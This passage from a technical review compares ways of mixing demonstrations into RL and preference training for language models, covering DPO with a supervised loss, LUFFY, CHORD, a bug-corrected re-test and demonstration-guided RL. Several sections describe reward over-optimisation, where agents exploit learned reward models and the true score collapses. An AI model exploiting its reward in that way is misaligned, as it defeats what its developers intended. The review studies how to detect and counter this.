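This looks as impractical as the worst-case methods described earlier, but it simplifies in three steps. First, under suitable conditions on the set of rewards, the order of the two choices makes no difference, so the adversary can choose first. Second, the learner's best reply to any reward r is the exponential formula, with a regularised value of λ ln Z. The bracket is then λ ln Z minus the reward of a baseline response y_b. Third, the same formula implies that

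λ ln Z − r(y_b) = −λ ln( p(y_b)/q(y_b) ).

Since q is fixed, this is λ times the supervised loss on the baseline response, plus a constant. Writing the preference loss in terms of the policy too, as DPO does, gives the objective

DPO loss + ηλ × average of −ln p(y_b).

The adversary's best choice is therefore a reward under which the baseline does nearly as well as any other policy, and the optimal policy for such a reward gives the baseline's responses high probability.

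Liu and colleagues prove that, with M comparisons, the resulting policy falls short of any well-covered policy by an amount of order 1/√M in true reward, not regularised reward. The well-covered policy can be much better than the demonstrator. The bound contains a factor of (1 + exp(R))², where R is the range of the reward. The factor is about 14 for R = 1 but about 485 million for R = 10. In the theorem, both η and λ shrink as 1/√M, so the weight on the supervised loss shrinks as 1/M.

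The theorem also requires the comparisons to cover the baseline. Liu and colleagues meet this condition by imitating the preferred responses in the comparison data. The theorem therefore doesn't automatically justify a loss on separate human demonstrations, which may not appear in any comparison.

The added loss also fixes the weakness of DPO noted earlier, that it doesn't control which other responses gain probability. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which response a beat response b. A policy that never gives b fits the data perfectly, even if it gives a third response, c, half the time and c is the worst of the three. Adding −ln p(a) to the loss moves all the probability to a.

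In tests on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, the improvement was consistent but small. GPT-4 preferred the new method's responses to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts each, the standard error is about four percentage points. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the new method raised the average from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. The log probability of preferred responses stayed notably higher during training than with DPO. This fits the theory but is indirect evidence about over-optimisation, because a model can keep those responses likely and still produce bad ones.

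### Expert solutions in training for reasoning

In training for reasoning, where a program checks the answers, a weak model may never solve a hard problem and so have nothing to learn from. Several methods from 2025 address this by mixing solutions from a stronger model into reinforcement learning.

LUFFY (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*) puts demonstrations directly into GRPO's groups and has no KL penalty. For each problem, the learner writes seven solutions and an expert, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, supplies the eighth. GRPO reinforces each solution in proportion to its reward minus the group average. If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the expert solution's weight is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. If six succeed, it is 0.125, and if all succeed, it is 0. The expert's influence on each problem therefore shrinks as the learner solves it more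 often, without a preset schedule.

CHORD, the method of Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, instead minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × supervised loss.

In CHORD, the weight μ on the supervised loss starts high and decays. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in one step. CHORD omits the KL penalty.

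Both methods adjust how much each token of an expert solution changes the learner. Under a plain supervised loss, tokens to which the learner assigns low probability have the largest effect, which Zhang and colleagues found could disrupt a model's existing abilities. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its accuracy on mathematics fell, rose above its starting level, then slipped as the model overfitted. Weighting each token by the learner's own probability avoids the disruption but mostly reinforces what the learner already does, and both teams saw the variety of the learner's output collapse.

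As a remedy, LUFFY passes the learner's probability p through p/(p + 0.1), while CHORD multiplies the supervised loss on each token by p(1 − p). The table shows the resulting push on the token's logit (the network's raw output for it), before any overall weight is applied.

| Learner's probability of the expert's token | Plain supervised loss | Weighted by p | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
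| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

LUFFY restores some of the gradient on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because these may contain skills it lacks. CHORD suppresses those tokens because they may disrupt training, and concentrates on tokens the model is uncertain about.

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Their method, LUFFY, averaged 50.1, compared with 48.2 for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 45.5 for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning with a plain supervised loss added averaged only 40.1, so adding a loss on demonstrations can give worse results than using no demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method, CHORD, beat supervised fine-tuning followed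 by reinforcement learning.

### A faulty baseline

Much of this advantage came from two software bugs that weakened the supervised baselines but not the blended methods, which ran on other software. Supervised training processes a large batch of examples in small pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that, in one common configuration, the widely used DeepSpeed library silently dropped every piece's gradient except the first. A bug in the OpenRLHF framework also misweighted examples of different lengths. Fixing both raised the supervised model's average on a similar set of benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0.

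Limozin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same base model and training problems. Their table includes four other blended methods. SRFT combines both losses in every batch, while HPT uses the supervised loss only when all the learner's attempts fail. Prefix-RFT has the learner complete partial expert solutions, and ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
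|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Supervised only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning, as first reported by Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | 44.8 |

The corrected two-stage recipe beats every blended method on mathematics by at least 3.8 points. With 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, it still scored 55.6 and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. SRFT still scores higher on other subjects. SRFT's supervised baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used.

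The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. On five benchmarks, the two-stage recipe averaged 43.7 and the best blended method 21.5. The supervised stage left the model solving about 60% of the training problems before reinforcement learning began, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%. Limozin and colleagues argue that a model that can't yet solve the problems gets almost no signal from its own attempts, and that these attempts dilute the signal from the expert. The token weights may also contribute. When a token has a probability of 0.01, LUFFY pushes the model toward it at most a fourteenth as strongly as the plain supervised loss does, so the model learns unfamiliar skills slowly.

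The re-test has limits. The scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a different prompt format for Llama. Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each. Their LUFFY run scored 46.3, below the published 50.1 in the table. They did not test CHORD, which started from a model with an established style and used only 5,000 demonstrations. No one in this comparison applied a blended method to a model that had already had sound supervised training, and Limozin and colleagues accept that doing so might bring further gains.

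Other methods use part of a demonstration as a starting point. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes R³, which starts the learner near the end of an expert solution and gradually moves the starting point earlier. UFT gives hints that shrink to nothing, and BREAD chooses where to branch off from the expert's solution based on the learner's progress. The partial demonstration makes success likely enough for the reward to be informative, and the learner can still finish in its own way.

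### Demonstrations as evidence about the reward

For text, inverse reinforcement learning can choose the reward that makes the demonstrated responses most probable under the exponential formula. With unlimited demonstrations and no restriction on the reward, training on this reward recovers the demonstrator's distribution, which supervised fine-tuning aims at directly. Inferring a reward first can help only if a reward fitted to limited data generalises better than a policy, or if the reward also draws on other evidence. SRL, which the same survey describes, takes a more direct approach by dividing a solution into steps and rewarding the learner for steps that resemble the expert's, so even a failed attempt can receive some reward.

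Comparisons are an obvious source of other evidence. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined them with demonstrations in nine games, without giving the agent the score. The agent first cloned an expert player. It then practised on a reward fitted to comparisons between clips of play 1.7 seconds long, while new comparisons kept arriving. Its training loss was

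Q-learning loss on the fitted reward + μ × margin loss on the demonstrations,

where the margin loss is the one from Hester and colleagues. In some runs, the demonstrations also shaped the reward. The team paired each clip from the agent's first comparisons with a random clip from a demonstration, and automatically recorded the demonstration as better. With 500 initial comparisons, this adds 1,000 more at no human cost. Ibarz and colleagues note that it closely resembles a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

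Demonstrations and comparisons together beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. Demonstrations mattered most where rewards were hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, an agent with comparisons but no demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Most of these results used simulated judges that followed the game's score. Human judges gave similar results in most games but clearly worse ones in three.

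The automatic labels, which always prefer the demonstration, helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, because the labels are wrong whenever the agent plays better than the demonstrator. In Enduro, where the expert was relatively weak, even demonstrations without automatic labels made the agent worse.

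Demonstrations did not make the reward model safe to optimise. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the learned reward rose in three games while the true score collapsed. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, people or simulated judges could mark down each exploit after it appeared, and the team saw no lasting failure of this kind.

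### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, propose changing the training objective instead of correcting the reward model. They score a demonstration for each prompt with the reward model and train the learner to match that score, using the last objective in the opening table. This objective penalises a response that exploits the reward model to score higher than the demonstration.

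In the example with three responses, the target is 0, so the demonstrated response earns 0, the plausible one −0.25 and the odd one −1. The learner therefore always gives the demonstrated response. But if the reward model also gave a nonsensical fourth response a score of 0, the objective would rate it as highly as the demonstrated one. The method keeps only a single number from each demonstration, so it depends on the reward model to separate good responses from bad ones at that score.

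The first test was to continue film reviews so that a sentiment classifier would rate them positive. Maximising the classifier's score with no penalty produced near-perfect scores, but a language-model judge found the text almost completely unnatural. A KL penalty prevented this, but its weight λ had to be found by search. A λ of 0.1 gave the best reviews, while 0.3 best matched the demonstrations' scores. Rita and colleagues matched those scores without searching over λ.

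The second test was summarising Reddit posts, with these results:

| Method | Reward model's score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 4.1 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 44 |
| Maximise score, no penalty | 5.6 | 95 |
| Maximise score, λ = 0.12 | 3.9 | 136 |
| Match score | 4.2 | 138 |
| Maximise score and brevity, tuned weight | 4.7 | 50 |
| Match score and length | 4.2 | 39 |

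Matching the score alone gave summaries more than three times as long as the human ones, because length was not part of the target. Adding length as a second target fixed this, whereas rewarding brevity required another search for the right weight. The method is probably most useful when there are several goals to balance, since demonstrations show how to balance them without weights.

However, the summarising test provides little evidence about over-optimisation. The judge rated the unpenalised model's summaries as highly as any others, so there was no over-optimisation to prevent. A learner that matches the demonstrations' scores also loses the chance to exceed them, and in this test it scored 4.2 instead of 5.6 with no visible gain in quality. The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt.

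### Which has worked better, and when?

When a program can check answers and good demonstrations are plentiful, the evidence favours supervised training on the demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, particularly for a model that starts out weak. It doesn't show that penalising departures from the supervised model adds anything, because Limozin and colleagues did not compare runs with and without such a penalty.

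A demonstration loss that continues during practice has the clearest support in games and robotics, where it helped agents reach rewards they would not have found by chance. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss and found no significant improvement, although their results in Enduro suggest that a permanent loss is a poor choice when the demonstrator is weak. In preference training from fixed data, imitating preferred responses has brought small gains over DPO. The three-response example suggests that the loss should matter most when λ is small and the reward model scores the demonstrated responses too low, but none of these experiments tested that case separately.

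Matching the demonstrations' scores suits a developer who wants to equal the demonstrators, has an exploitable reward model and finds it impractical to search for λ. A penalty or an added loss is better if the goal is to surpass the demonstrators, since both let the learner earn higher scores than the demonstrations.

The robot study by Poyarkov and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing a reference with a loss. It used the same demonstrations for both, and they performed about equally well. For language models trained on human preferences, none of these studies compares all three approaches using the same demonstrations, preference data and tuning effort. Rita and colleagues tuned the KL penalty but did not test an added loss, Liu and colleagues compared their loss only with DPO, and the reasoning studies had no reward model.
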